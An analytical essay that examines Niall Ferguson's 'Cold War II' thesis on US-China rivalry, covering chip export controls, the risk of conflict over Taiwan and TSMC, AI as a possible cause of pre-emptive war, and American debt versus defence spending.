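# Niall Ferguson on AI and the second Cold War between the United States and China

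## What Ferguson means by a second Cold War

"Cold War II" is the historian Niall Ferguson's name for the present rivalry between the United States and China. He argues that it resembles the American–Soviet contest closely enough to share its name, and that new technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), could make it the more dangerous of the two. Ferguson works at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and is the biographer of Henry Kissinger, who began the American opening to Communist China with a secret visit to Beijing in 1971. He wrote a column for Bloomberg and joined The Free Press, an online publication, in June 2024.

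Ferguson uses "cold war" to mean a rivalry on several fronts at once that stops short of open war. He repeatedly quotes George Orwell's phrase from October 1945, a "peace that is no peace". He names the fronts as technological, ideological and geopolitical in *In focus*, a profile published by the Swiss bank Pictet.

### When it began

Ferguson has given more than one date for when he arrived at the idea of a second Cold War. In a 2023 interview for the Hoover Institution, he said he started talking about it in 2018, after seeing a map of the world according to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that Washington was shutting out of its 5G networks. The United States and its close allies were refusing Huawei's equipment, poorer countries were buying it, and a third group hoped for a bit of both. To him it looked like a map of the old Cold War. But *America and China Are Entering the Dark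 Forest*, which he published in July 2020, dates the insight to early 2019. He had made the argument in print by March 2019, in his contribution to Chang, Auslin and Ferguson's *The Growth of Chinese Power and Influence* (2019). Others had the same idea, and in October 2018 a Financial Times column described a speech by Vice President Mike Pence as a de facto declaration of cold war.

Ferguson also gives different dates for the start of the conflict. In December 2019 he wrote that future historians would choose 2019. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2026, he said the two countries had been in a second Cold War since about 2018. In 2025 he told Nathan Gardels, in *America Is In A Late Republic Stage Like Rome*, that the "interwar period" ended in 2012, when Xi Jinping came to power, or at the latest in 2016, with Donald Trump's election. In *Most threatening when weak?*, Ferguson (2021)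 argues that cold wars, unlike hot ones, have no opening day, and that most Americans took years to notice the first. This is a fair defence, but it also makes his claim hard to disprove.

Ferguson's favourite authority to cite is Kissinger. In November 2019, at a conference in Beijing, Ferguson asked him whether the two countries were in a cold war, and Kissinger replied that they were in its "foothills". A year later, by Ferguson's account, Kissinger said they were in the "mountain passes" (MercoPress (2020) has "mountain path"). In 2022, Ferguson says, Kissinger told him the second Cold War would be more dangerous than the first. These remarks are good support for the claim that a second Cold War has begun, though Kissinger drew a different conclusion from it in 2019. According to Bloomberg's *Kissinger Says U.S. and China Are in the ‘Foothills of a Cold War’* (2019), he said "foothills"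 to stress that it was not too late, and he wanted both governments to work on the political causes of the tension.

### The evidence he offers

Ferguson's main point about technology is that there are only two contenders. He said in 2023 that nobody else would win even a bronze medal in AI and quantum computing. He watched Trump's 2018 trade war turn into a contest over 5G, AI, online payments and quantum computing. In *Ukraine, Israel, Taiwan*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Ferguson (2023) added hypersonic missiles, drone swarms and vaccines to the list. Vaccines are an odd entry, since he had said earlier that year that China utterly failed to produce the Covid vaccines it had boasted of. Under a fourth heading, economics, he set the dollar's dominance against China's digital currency and described semiconductors as the new oil.

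Ferguson bases his case that the conflict is ideological on Xi, whom he takes seriously and literally as a Marxist-Leninist. As a visiting professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he found it harder and harder to discuss the Cultural Revolution in class. A senior party researcher told him that the Politburo's Standing Committee was rereading Marx and Engels. Ferguson also says that Xi has banned universities from teaching Western ideas such as democracy and the rule of law. He contrasts this with the American system, which has two parties and courts that can constrain even a president.

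Ferguson's geopolitical evidence includes Taiwan, which he thinks is the most likely flashpoint, and the South China Sea. He also cites the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of infrastructure lending abroad), some 700 "safe cities" outside China, and wars in which the two superpowers' armies are not fighting each other. He compares Ukraine to Korea in 1950, as the hot war that showed everyone there were two blocs, and points out that roughly the same countries line up on each side. Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023 reminds him of the Yom Kippur War of 1973.

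A stranger piece of evidence comes from Chinese science fiction. In the 2020 column, Ferguson says he got the idea partly from binge-reading it, in particular Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest*, in which any civilisation that detects another has to destroy it. He reads the novel as a guide to Chinese thinking under Xi. A bestseller is weak evidence of a government's strategy, even when a senior party adviser has praised the novelist. Ferguson gives stronger evidence in the same column. He asked the Chinese head of a major international institution why no Chinese delegate ever contradicted him about Cold War II, and the man answered, "Because I agree with you!"

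### The differences he concedes

Ferguson accepts that the two cold wars differ. His standard reply is that the two world wars also differed, and nobody disputes their names. The largest difference is economic. The United States traded very little with the Soviet Union, but in 2007 Ferguson and the economist Moritz Schularick found the American and Chinese economies so entangled that they coined the word "Chimerica" for the pair. In 2019 he counted between 350,000 and 400,000 Chinese students in the United States and 2.3 million Chinese immigrants. He says contact on that scale makes spying far easier for China than it ever was for the Soviets.

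Ferguson does not think trade keeps the peace. In the London lecture he argued that lopsided interdependence helped cause the conflict. China's share of the total US trade deficit peaked at 48% in 2015. In the 2021 essay he also took up a suggestion from Nigel Inkster, a former British intelligence officer, that Britain and Germany before 1914 might be the better comparison, since they too traded heavily. If that comparison is right, it supports his warning that trade won't prevent conflict, but it also makes "cold war" a poor name for the rivalry, because Britain and Germany ended up in open war.

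Ferguson once argued against the idea of a second Cold War more forcefully than most of his critics. In a May 2019 column carried by Jewish World Review (2019), he worried that the idea might become a self-fulfilling prophecy and wrote that "2019 isn't 1949". He argued that the world was not bipolar, because not all Europeans would comply if America told them to boycott Huawei, and China did not control India. He preferred a comparison with the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, a many-sided struggle that ended in compromise. When Gardels asked him in 2025 whether the world was now bipolar, he said yes. The war in Ukraine seems to have been the main reason he changed his mind.

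Ferguson concludes that the United States could lose the second Cold War, because China is a stronger economic rival than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet economy never exceeded 44% of the American one. China's economy passed America's in 2014 by purchasing power, which adjusts for local prices, and in 2025 Ferguson put it at roughly 70% of America's in current dollars.

### From useful rivalry to fear of defeat

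At first Ferguson rather welcomed the rivalry with China. In March 2019 he wrote that a new Cold War was "not necessarily" a bad thing, because the last one had brought huge investment in technology and he saw little sign of the proxy wars that were its worst feature. In *The New York Times* that December, he suggested that the benefits could well outweigh the drawbacks. By July 2020 he was calling the conflict "inevitable and desirable", because it had jolted Americans into trying to stay ahead in AI and quantum computing.

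By October 2022, Ferguson (2022) was recommending détente, an agreed easing of tension between rivals. *We’re All Soviets Now* (Ferguson, 2024), his first column for The Free Press, likened the United States to the decaying Soviet Union of the 1970s and 1980s, with its permanent deficits, ageing leaders and unhealthy population. It had struck him, he wrote, that "we—and not the Chinese—might be the Soviets".

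The UnPopulist's *Niall Ferguson*, a hostile reply of July 2024, traces this change and attributes it to his dislike of American progressives. Its figures are its strongest evidence. Output per head in the United States was about three and a half times the Soviet level in 1991, and NATO accounts for 55% of the world's military spending, more than three times the combined share of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These figures do make "late Soviet America" look like a provocation. But describing Ferguson as an optimist turned pessimist oversimplifies his views. In his cheerful essay of March 2019, he already wrote that it was "far from clear" that the West would win, and he already worried more about enemies at home than about China. He was still hopeful in 2025, when he told Gardels that China's system would unravel over the next ten or twenty years because it lacks political competition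 and real rule of law, and that free societies would probably prevail by out-innovating it. He fears the period before then, because totalitarian states do most harm at the height of their strength. He has been inconsistent about innovation, though. In the undated Pictet profile, he expects China to outpace the United States in technology, citing its cheap open-source AI models and its electricity supply.

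### Does the label fit?

Ferguson's colleagues were not persuaded at first that this was a second Cold War. He debated the question with the economist John Cochrane and the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster in the Hoover Institution's *Cold War 2* (2020), and the three did not agree. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China and the United States* (2022) says the framing "now seems inevitable".

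Quillette's *Will There Be a New Cold War with China?* (2020) challenged Ferguson's definition. In 1945 Soviet troops were deep in Europe, and Stalin was imposing his own system on the countries they held. Communism aimed to destroy the Western order and had followers inside the West. China has no such satellites and little interest in exporting its model. Ferguson himself had written that Cold War II need not feature proxy wars or nuclear brinkmanship, and that the Belt and Road Initiative did not aim at world revolution. The article argued that without these features, the rivalry is antagonism between two great powers and hardly needs to be called a cold war.

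This objection works against Ferguson's 2019 position, but he has since restored many of the features he had removed from his account of a cold war. He now calls Ukraine the first hot war of Cold War II, with each superpower backing a side whose defeat it could not accept, and he expects a Taiwan crisis to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis. Events gave him reason to revise his view. Still, he counted the absence of proxy wars as a feature of the new Cold War in 2019 and their presence as proof of it in 2023, which is reason to be cautious about a thesis that can accommodate both.

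Fair Observer's *Cold War II Has No Script* (2026) objects that neither Washington nor Beijing has a mission today, whereas Americans and Soviets each thought they were building the future of humanity. It argues that Washington now defends the status quo, while Beijing asks for a fairer application of existing international law. The author put this to several chatbots and printed the reply from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. According to part of that reply, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was able to back down over Cuba in 1962 because he still believed communism would outlast capitalism, a comfort that Xi and Trump lack. A chatbot's agreement with a leading question is not evidence, and Ferguson's account of Cuba counts against the claim. He says that Khrushchev's deal with the Kennedys was secret, so he looked humiliated, and that it more or less ended his career.

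Ferguson only partly answers the main charge. His Tsinghua stories and Xi's bans suggest that the party believes its doctrine, including the part about an inevitable collision with the imperialist West, but they do not show that it wants converts. When he explains China's appeal in Africa or Central Asia, he talks about things China can sell, such as cheap telecoms, roads and surveillance cameras that help a weak government control crowds. Ideology is the weakest of the three parts of his analogy.

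Someone who calls the rivalry a second Cold War, rather than plain "great-power rivalry", is mainly predicting that the two sides will probably not fight each other directly. The political scientist Graham Allison studied earlier cases of a rising power threatening a ruling one and judged war between the United States and China more likely than not. Ferguson answered in 2019 that the two countries might not be destined for a hot war but were on track for a cold one. He told Reaction in 2022 that he expects the worst danger to come early. He also thinks only luck kept the first Cold War from becoming a third world war.

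Ferguson also hoped that a foreign rival would unite Americans, and told the Hoover Institution that the country "needs an external foe". Republicans and Democrats did converge on China, but on little else. As that remark suggests, he uses the term "cold war" to rouse people as well as to describe the world. He recalled telling Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman, that Americans had to understand they were in a cold war or they would lose it.

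The "cold war" label fits technology better. Ferguson says the leading power in a cold war tries to stop its rival from catching up, and since 2022 Washington has openly tried to do this by limiting China's access to chips.

### The chips behind the argument

Training and running a leading AI model takes enormous processing power, or compute, which comes from large numbers of advanced chips. American firms, especially Nvidia, design most of the best chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips to its customers' designs. To make the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, which print patterns onto silicon with light of very short wavelength. Ferguson said in 2021 that China could not design cutting-edge chips without American software or make them without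 ASML's machines, that no Chinese-made chip could rival TSMC's best, and that the country spent as much on imported semiconductors as on imported oil. Export controls, the government rules that restrict such sales, exploit that dependence. The US Commerce Department's 2022 rules cut China off from the most sophisticated chips and from the people and technology needed to make them. Ferguson considers these controls more important than the tariffs because they target China's ability to compete in AI.

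## Chips, export controls and the danger of war over Taiwan

Ferguson once thought that China's dependence on foreign chips might help keep the second Cold War peaceful, but he now thinks it could lead to a war over Taiwan.

Ferguson took a hopeful view in an interview headed *The Second Cold War*, which probably dates from 2020. He said China led America in online payments but had made "a huge strategic mistake" in failing to see how heavily it relied on imported semiconductors. Someone at TSMC had told him that the mainland was five years behind, as it had been five years earlier, and would still be five years behind in another five. He therefore thought the rivalry could be a "pure tech competition", without wars like those in Korea and Vietnam.

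The forecast from TSMC has held up well. The company's founder, Morris Chang, gave the same figure in April 2021, according to Slashdot's *TSMC Founder Says China's Semiconductor Industry Still Five Years Behind*, and said China had spent tens of billions of dollars on subsidies over 20 years. In July 2025 Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, put the Chinese chipmaker SMIC five to six years behind TSMC, according to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025). Ferguson was right about the gap, but he no longer expects it to prevent war.

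### Oil, Cuba and Suez

In *A Taiwan Crisis May Mark the End of the American Empire* (March 2021), Ferguson argued that Taiwan mattered more to Beijing than all other issues combined. His best evidence is the record of Kissinger's secret talks in 1971. Kissinger arrived with six topics, but the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, kept returning to Taiwan, "the only question between us two". One of Xi's economic advisers later told Ferguson that recovering the island was Xi's most cherished objective and his reason for ending the two-term limit on his presidency.

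TSMC adds an economic motive to this old grievance. Ferguson wrote that "semiconductors, not data, are the new oil" and that whoever rules Taiwan may rule the world. Others had made the comparison before him. In a June 2020 article quoted by Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, Steve Blank wrote that controlling advanced chipmaking might prove to be like controlling the oil supply in the twentieth century.

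Ferguson took his Cuban comparison from a fellow columnist, Max Hastings, who had written that Taiwan stirs the Chinese as Cuba stirred Americans 60 years earlier. In 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba, and Khrushchev had to decide whether his ships would run the blockade. In a crisis over Taiwan, China would impose the blockade and the American navy would have to run it. "We would be in the Khrushchev situation", Ferguson told the Hoover Institution in 2023. He pointed out that a Soviet submarine commander had ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and was stopped only because a superior officer happened to be aboard. In his 2021 essay on China's weakness, Ferguson also compared Taiwan to Berlin in symbolic weight and to the Persian Gulf in economic importance.

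Ferguson's favourite analogy was the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel tried to take back the Suez Canal from Egypt by force. American opposition set off a run on the pound, and Britain had to give up. Ferguson expected that if the United States lost Taiwan, or declined to fight for it, Asians would conclude that American predominance was over, and investors would sell dollars and US government debt. He doubted that President Biden would fight for Taiwan.

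The financial half of this analogy is weak. Suez hurt Britain because its most powerful ally turned on it, and it is hard to name a country that could do the same to the United States. Ferguson told the Hoover Institution that the pound fell from $4.86 in the days of empire to $1.07 in 2022, as a warning of what can happen to a country that loses at geopolitics. But Britain had already devalued to $2.80 in 1949, so more than half of that fall came before Suez. The part about reputation is more convincing, since America's Asian allies rely on its promises much as Taiwan does.

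### For and against export controls

The Biden administration announced its chip controls on October 7, 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called them "a genuine landmark". Ferguson was doubtful in his first recorded reaction, a month later on Tim Ferriss's podcast (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, 2022). He agreed that it would be extremely hard to build another TSMC on the mainland, but as a historian he thought it "a stretch" that sanctions could keep America's main adversary behind permanently.

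Ferguson also thought the controls gave Xi more reason to take Taiwan, where by his figure TSMC makes 92% of the world's most sophisticated chips. He reasoned that if Xi couldn't buy those chips, Xi might as well try to seize the factories. Even if the attempt failed and somebody blew up the factories, Xi would be no worse off than before, and the Americans would be much worse off. Ferguson said Washington was not paying enough attention to this risk.

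In his 2021 essay, Ferguson cited the precedent of the American oil embargo of August 1941, which led Japan to attack Pearl Harbor four months later. Graham Allison had asked in June 2020 whether cutting off Huawei's chips might repeat it, in *Could Donald Trump's War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?*, published in The National Interest. Comparing chip export controls to an oil embargo exaggerates the pressure they create, because a navy can't operate without fuel, while a country without the best chips can still use older ones that need more electricity and time.

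"No worse off" is also too strong. If an attack on Taiwan failed, China would lose lives and trade, and Xi might lose his position. China also still gets chips from TSMC by other routes. Miller said a network of shell companies smuggled several million of them to Huawei before the network closed in 2024.

By May 2023 Ferguson sounded more favourable to the export controls. He told the Hoover Institution that the United States had in effect imposed its sanctions "ex-ante rather than waiting for a showdown", and that it had to fight "above all" to maintain its technological leadership. In the meantime, he wanted to avoid a showdown over Taiwan and buy time, as Kissinger had in the 1970s. He did not say how Washington could keep China behind without creating the danger he had described to Ferriss. His 2026 paper on AI treats China's lack of chips as the main reason for America's lead and quotes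 the AI company Anthropic calling the controls "incredibly successful", but Ferguson does not say there whether he would keep, tighten or lift them.

### Why China might strike first

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover working paper from June, Ferguson (2026) argues that China may resort to pre-emption, which means striking or seizing something first because one expects to be attacked or to fall further behind.

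Ferguson argues that the United States leads in AI mainly because it spends much more on compute and can get the best chips, which China can't make cheaply or in large numbers without ASML's machines. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Ferguson takes Mythos as proof that a lead in AI can be a weapon. He therefore compares America's position to the one it held from August 1945 to August 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Ferguson thinks Xi can't count on American restraint and may therefore act before the Americans launch a cyberattack on China's weaker systems. Xi's most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC, which would give China the supply of advanced chips it lacks.

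Ferguson thinks this crisis is much closer than most experts assume. He rejects the view that Xi will wait for Taiwan's January 2028 election and hope for a political solution.

Ferguson has long argued that a closing window of opportunity can lead to war. He told Nikkei in September 2021 that big wars usually begin when the aggressor "thinks that time is not on its side". Earlier that year he had worried that American plans to arm Taiwan would tempt China to attack before they were complete. He had the same worry about the chip controls in 2022 and about the threat of an American cyberattack in 2026. He told Ferriss that the showdown could come in 2024, when Taiwan was due to hold an election, but the election passed without one. He also told Ferriss that a crisis in the Middle East would probably come first, and within a year Hamas had attacked Israel.

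### What Mythos can and cannot do

Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. It also linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take full control of a machine. Drawing on an article by Naveen Krishnan, Ferguson explains that this favours attackers because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. He accepts that defenders may regain the advantage in time.

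This is good evidence that AI can break into ordinary software, but not that it could disarm China. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb before 1949, whereas China has nuclear missiles and, Ferguson says, is adding to them rapidly. He does not explain how a cyberattack would stop China from firing them. If it couldn't, an American first strike would be extremely reckless, and Xi would have less reason to expect one.

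Disclosing the flaws that Mythos finds also makes it less useful as a weapon. OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux are open-source, so a Chinese engineer can install the same repairs as an American one. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to more than 50 large organisations, including the Linux Foundation. The United States can no longer use the flaws they repair against China. Beijing should worry instead about the flaws that an American agency finds and keeps secret.

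Anthropic estimates that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and Ferguson wrote that "for at least six months" the United States would have such a model and China would not. A government that expects to have its own Mythos within a year or so has little reason to risk a world war for one. Ferguson's argument therefore works only if each American model opens a new gap before China has closed the last. Anthropic is hoping for something like this, and in May 2026 it urged Washington to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". That goal probably supports Ferguson's case more than Mythos itself does, because it gives Beijing reason to think that waiting won't help.

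Ferguson's evidence that Beijing is afraid is thin. The one Chinese statement he cites is an article by Chen Yixin, the head of State Security, who called for "research and prevention of potential risks from frontier technologies". An official in almost any country could have written that. The American statements he cites are better evidence, because they could worry a suspicious reader in Beijing. They include the Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance" and the Pentagon's plan for an "AI-first" fighting force.

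He also argues that press reports of AI choosing targets in the American war with Iran in 2026 almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance, but frightened America's adversaries anyway. Yet the Chinese also saw, he says, that AI could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz and that the Americans had used up an alarming share of their munitions. So Xi might attack because the United States looks too strong or because it looks too weak, though only the first reason has much to do with AI.

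### Stalin and the atomic monopoly

Stalin did not attack the United States when it had the only atomic bombs and had just used two of them. Instead, he had Soviet scientists build one, which they tested in August 1949.

Ferguson calls his analogy "admittedly imperfect" and stresses President Truman's self-restraint, which he can't see in today's American leaders. Truman's restraint helps to explain why the Americans did not strike the Soviets. But in Ferguson's argument China is the side that strikes first, so he also needs to explain why the Soviet Union did not. He says that people who expect Xi to wait misunderstand "the paranoid psychology of any Marxist-Leninist leader", but that description fits Stalin as well as anyone, and he waited.

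Stalin did take risks short of war. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. The dispute was about Germany's future and a new West German currency, not the bomb, but it shows that the weaker side may test the stronger one even when the latter has a terrifying weapon. In 1950, after he had his own bomb, Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South. If his behavior is a guide, China may be more dangerous once it has caught up.

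One difference between the two cases helps Ferguson. Stalin could not get the bomb by occupying a factory on an island near his coast.

### Could China use TSMC?

Ferguson takes his scenario from Eyck Freymann, who wrote a study of the Belt and Road Initiative. China would repeat its longstanding claim that Taiwan is Chinese territory and announce that it will therefore collect customs duties on the island's imports. Ships would have to deal with Chinese officials, and China would not need to invade or blockade Taiwan. If the United States accepted this, it would concede Chinese sovereignty in practice, but if it refused, its navy might have to use force over what Beijing would call a tax matter.

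This is the most plausible part of the argument. It resembles the Berlin blockade in that the other side has to decide whether to start shooting, and an airlift for an island of 23 million people would be far harder than the one for West Berlin. But controlling customs would not by itself give Beijing control of TSMC. Beijing could hold up the materials TSMC imports until its managers cooperated, and Ferguson leaves out this step, which would give the Taiwanese government, TSMC's customers and the American navy time to respond. The general idea isn't new, since Collins and Erickson (2023) asked in *Silicon Hegemon* in September of that year whether China could take over Taiwan's chip industry without invading.

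If China captured TSMC, the factories would still depend on the Dutch machines and American software that Ferguson listed in 2021, and on people to service the machines. Washington could also extend its 2022 export controls to the captured company.

Ferguson replies that such threats "ring hollow". He argues that the Americans would not destroy the factories that give them their advantage in compute, and that a Dutch company might not enforce American sanctions while relations between the United States and Europe are in disarray. His doubt about the Dutch is reasonable. Whether the Americans would destroy the factories depends on how China takes over. After an invasion, the United States would already have lost the chips and would lose little more by destroying the factories. After a customs takeover, as in Freymann's scenario, TSMC might go on selling to Nvidia, and the Americans would then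 have strong reason to leave the factories standing. Ferguson's claim holds best in that case, but there China gains leverage over the American supply rather than simply ending it.

Ferguson puts America's advantage in compute at "eleven-fold". The figure comes from a statement of May 14, 2026, in which Anthropic forecast that if the United States strengthens its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute, it "will have access to roughly 11 times more compute" than China's AI sector. Ferguson quotes the condition, but a few paragraphs later he writes as though TSMC's factories already provide the advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and was arguing for tighter controls when it made the forecast. Ferguson's argument would hold with a smaller number, but he should not have treated this forecast as a measurement.

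### The chip balance in late 2026

American policy has become less consistent since the controls began. George Magnus writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *How the Nvidia saga hurts China* (2026) that the Trump administration tightened some of the controls and relaxed several others. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is good but not the best, to approved Chinese customers. The aim was to keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology so that they would not develop their own. Magnus thinks this was naive. China has wanted to lead in chips since the 1990s and has spent more than $150 billion on it, but is still second. It will accept worse chips for now because the Communist Party believes China can eventually match and overtake the United States.

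Magnus also doubts that the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. The economics writer Duncan Weldon had suggested that they would push China to innovate and leave it with a stronger chip industry. Magnus replies that they "simply underline decisions already taken". If he is right, Beijing was already planning to do without American chips, so lifting the controls would not make it abandon that plan, and Ferguson's worry of 2022 is somewhat less convincing.

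China is also five years behind in chip manufacturing but not as far behind in AI. Magnus calls it "a feisty competitor and even a pace-setter in AI models", although Miller found in 2025 that many of its AI data centres were partly idle. China's progress in AI despite its weaker chips reduces the value of seizing TSMC.

Selling China the H200 probably makes war a little less likely. TSMC makes the H200, so a war that wrecked its factories would now deprive China of a chip it can legally buy. The party's confidence in its own chip industry matters more. Ferguson told Nikkei that aggressors act when they think time is against them. Xi's government seems to think time is on its side in chips. When Magnus was writing, Xi was about to host Trump and Vladimir Putin at a summit in Shenzhen, with the US-China trade truce on the agenda. A leader who expected an American attack at any moment would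 not host such a summit, though summits have preceded wars.

Magnus expects the recent revelations about Nvidia's business to lead to tighter controls. Tighter controls would bring back the danger Ferguson described to Ferriss. The danger would be greatest if China could neither buy advanced chips nor make them while the American lead kept growing.

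## Whether AI is a race, and who can afford it

On October 20, 2026, Ferguson published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* with Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They argue that the United States and China are building a new kind of empire out of AI. They suggest that the outcome may depend on who can finance the race, rather than who first builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can.

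### What makes AI imperial

IPP评论's translation, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), defines an empire as a political entity whose authority and influence reach across large territories and populations without those people's explicit consent, with a centre that gives orders and a periphery that obeys them.

They call AI an imperial technology partly because it makes scarce resources matter again. From the 1970s to the 2010s, software companies could copy their products at almost no cost. AI models get better as developers add training data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and this takes energy, minerals, advanced chips and enormous amounts of capital. A country that can't reach some minimum of these can't compete.

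AI also has a centre, the few American and Chinese companies that control the best models, and everyone else depends on it. A government may run public services on a model it can't inspect, and a firm may build its product on an interface whose owner can raise the price or shut it down overnight. Congo and Indonesia supply minerals, and workers in Kenya and the Philippines label training data for a few dollars an hour. The three authors compare this to a plantation economy, in which the periphery sells raw materials cheaply and buys them back at a markup.

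Their last reason is that AI has chokepoints. They argue that Britain's power in the nineteenth century came less from its territory than from coaling stations, the Suez Canal, undersea telegraph cables and the pound. Today's equivalents are chips, minerals and models, which the centre can turn on and off. China planned its position, and in 2017 its State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. America's position grew out of private capital, light regulation and improvised export controls.

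The chokepoint argument is strong for chips but much weaker for models. Chinese laboratories release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* gives the example of AfriqueQwen-14B, a version of a Chinese model that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy already on someone else's computer, although the owner still needs chips to run it.

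Countries on the periphery also have more choice than the word "empire" suggests. In June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica, the American-led group for AI supply chains. Three weeks later, in Shanghai, he signed Kazakhstan up as a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A former Kazakh diplomat told Chan and Tang (2026), in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, that "everyone is hedging". A country that chooses to join both sides doesn't fit a definition of empire that requires the absence of consent. But experts also told Chan and Tang that countries may be running out of time to choose freely. If that time runs out, the essay's description will fit better.

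### Chips against electricity

The United States and China are each strong mostly where the other is weak. The United States has the best chips and models, but it lacks minerals and its power grid is old. China has plenty of electricity and factories, but not the most advanced chips.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, estimated in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%, an advantage of about seven-fold. This estimate suits Ferguson's purposes better than Anthropic's eleven-fold forecast because it describes the present.

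The economist Andrew Watt, who replied to the essay on Substack, thinks electricity gives China the fundamental advantage. That is debatable, because the American weakness looks easier to fix with money. The United States can buy turbines and build power lines, though slowly and over local objections, whereas decades of subsidies have not closed China's gap in chips. It therefore matters how much money is available.

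### The trilemma and the *Dreadnought*

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that a great power can probably have only two of three things: a technological lead, global strategic commitments and generous welfare at home.

Their test case is the naval race before the First World War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship whose main guns were all heavy. It made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's, and so gave Germany a chance to compete from a nearly equal start. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, while a Liberal government was adding social spending, such as the old-age pensions it introduced in 1908.

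But Britain passed this test. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed higher taxes on the rich to pay for both battleships and pensions. His budget passed only after a constitutional fight with the House of Lords, and by 1912 Germany was shifting money back to its army. When war came in 1914, Britain had the largest navy and empire, and it had kept its pensions. The debts that forced it to sell imperial assets after 1945 came from fighting two world wars. If the United States follows the same course, a war over Taiwan is more likely to ruin it than the cost of data centres.

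The trilemma is a budget constraint, which a government can loosen by raising taxes or growing the economy. An American president would find this harder than Lloyd George did. Lloyd George's pensions were tiny and began at 70, whereas Social Security and Medicare are among the largest items in the federal budget, and few American politicians will campaign on higher taxes.

The comparison is also imperfect because British taxpayers paid for the dreadnoughts, while private investors are paying for most American AI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts private AI investment in the United States at $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal non-defence research money in 2025. According to *KI-Imperien* (Schock 2026), a second-hand summary, the essay puts American companies' investment at more than $600 billion in 2026, mostly on credit. If the investment fails, shareholders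 and lenders will lose first. China relies more on state banks, so its government carries more of the risk.

A bust could still cost the US Treasury money, through lost tax revenue or a rescue of the lenders. Ferguson seems to expect a bust, since he wrote in The Free Press of the financial crisis that "invariably occurs at the tail end of a febrile investment boom". This potential cost is the best link between the AI boom and the public debt, and it is separate from the argument about battleships and pensions.

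### Ferguson's Law

The essay's warning about American debt rests on Ferguson's (2025) earlier argument, in *Ferguson's Law*, that any great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defence "risks ceasing to be a great power". He traced the idea to Adam Ferguson, a Scottish philosopher who warned in 1767 that easy credit tempts governments into ruin.

A government must pay its creditors or they will stop lending, and in a democracy it usually loses fewer votes by cutting the armed forces than by cutting other programmes. Defence spending therefore shrinks as interest payments rise. Rivals notice and conclude that aggression has become less risky. The Hoover Institution's *Ferguson's Law* (2026) lists Habsburg Spain, revolutionary France, the Ottoman Empire and Britain after the First World War as examples of this pattern.

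By the essay's figures, US spending on interest overtook spending on defence in 2024, at about $881 billion to $874 billion. These figures agree with the shares that Ferguson took from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's official forecaster: 3.1% of GDP for interest and 3.0% for defence. The gap is less than 1%, so the result depends on what one counts. The Department of Veterans Affairs spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and if that counted as defence, defence spending would still have been higher than interest. Ferguson has a good reason to leave it out, since veterans' pensions don't help to deter China.

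In his 2025 paper, Ferguson defines debt service as interest plus repayments of principal, but for the United States he counts only interest. The Treasury repays trillions of dollars of maturing debt every year with new borrowing, so by his stated definition, US debt service overtook defense spending long ago.

The gap between interest and military spending has widened since 2024. Interest rose to $952 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for March 2026* (2026) shows that interest grew by 7% in the first half of fiscal 2026, while Pentagon spending grew by 4%. After nine months, interest was up by $98 billion from a year earlier and military spending by $30 billion, according to CBO figures reported by Taxpayers for Common Sense. Ferguson is right about the direction, and on his preferred measure interest now exceeds military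 spending by more than a rounding error.

Debt may not be the main reason interest payments overtook defence spending. By Ferguson's figures, interest averaged 1.8% of GDP and defence 6.4% between the Cuban Missile Crisis and the fall of the Berlin Wall. Since then, interest has risen by 1.3 points and defence has fallen by 3.4. Most of the change therefore comes from lower defence spending, and much of that fall came in the 1990s because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

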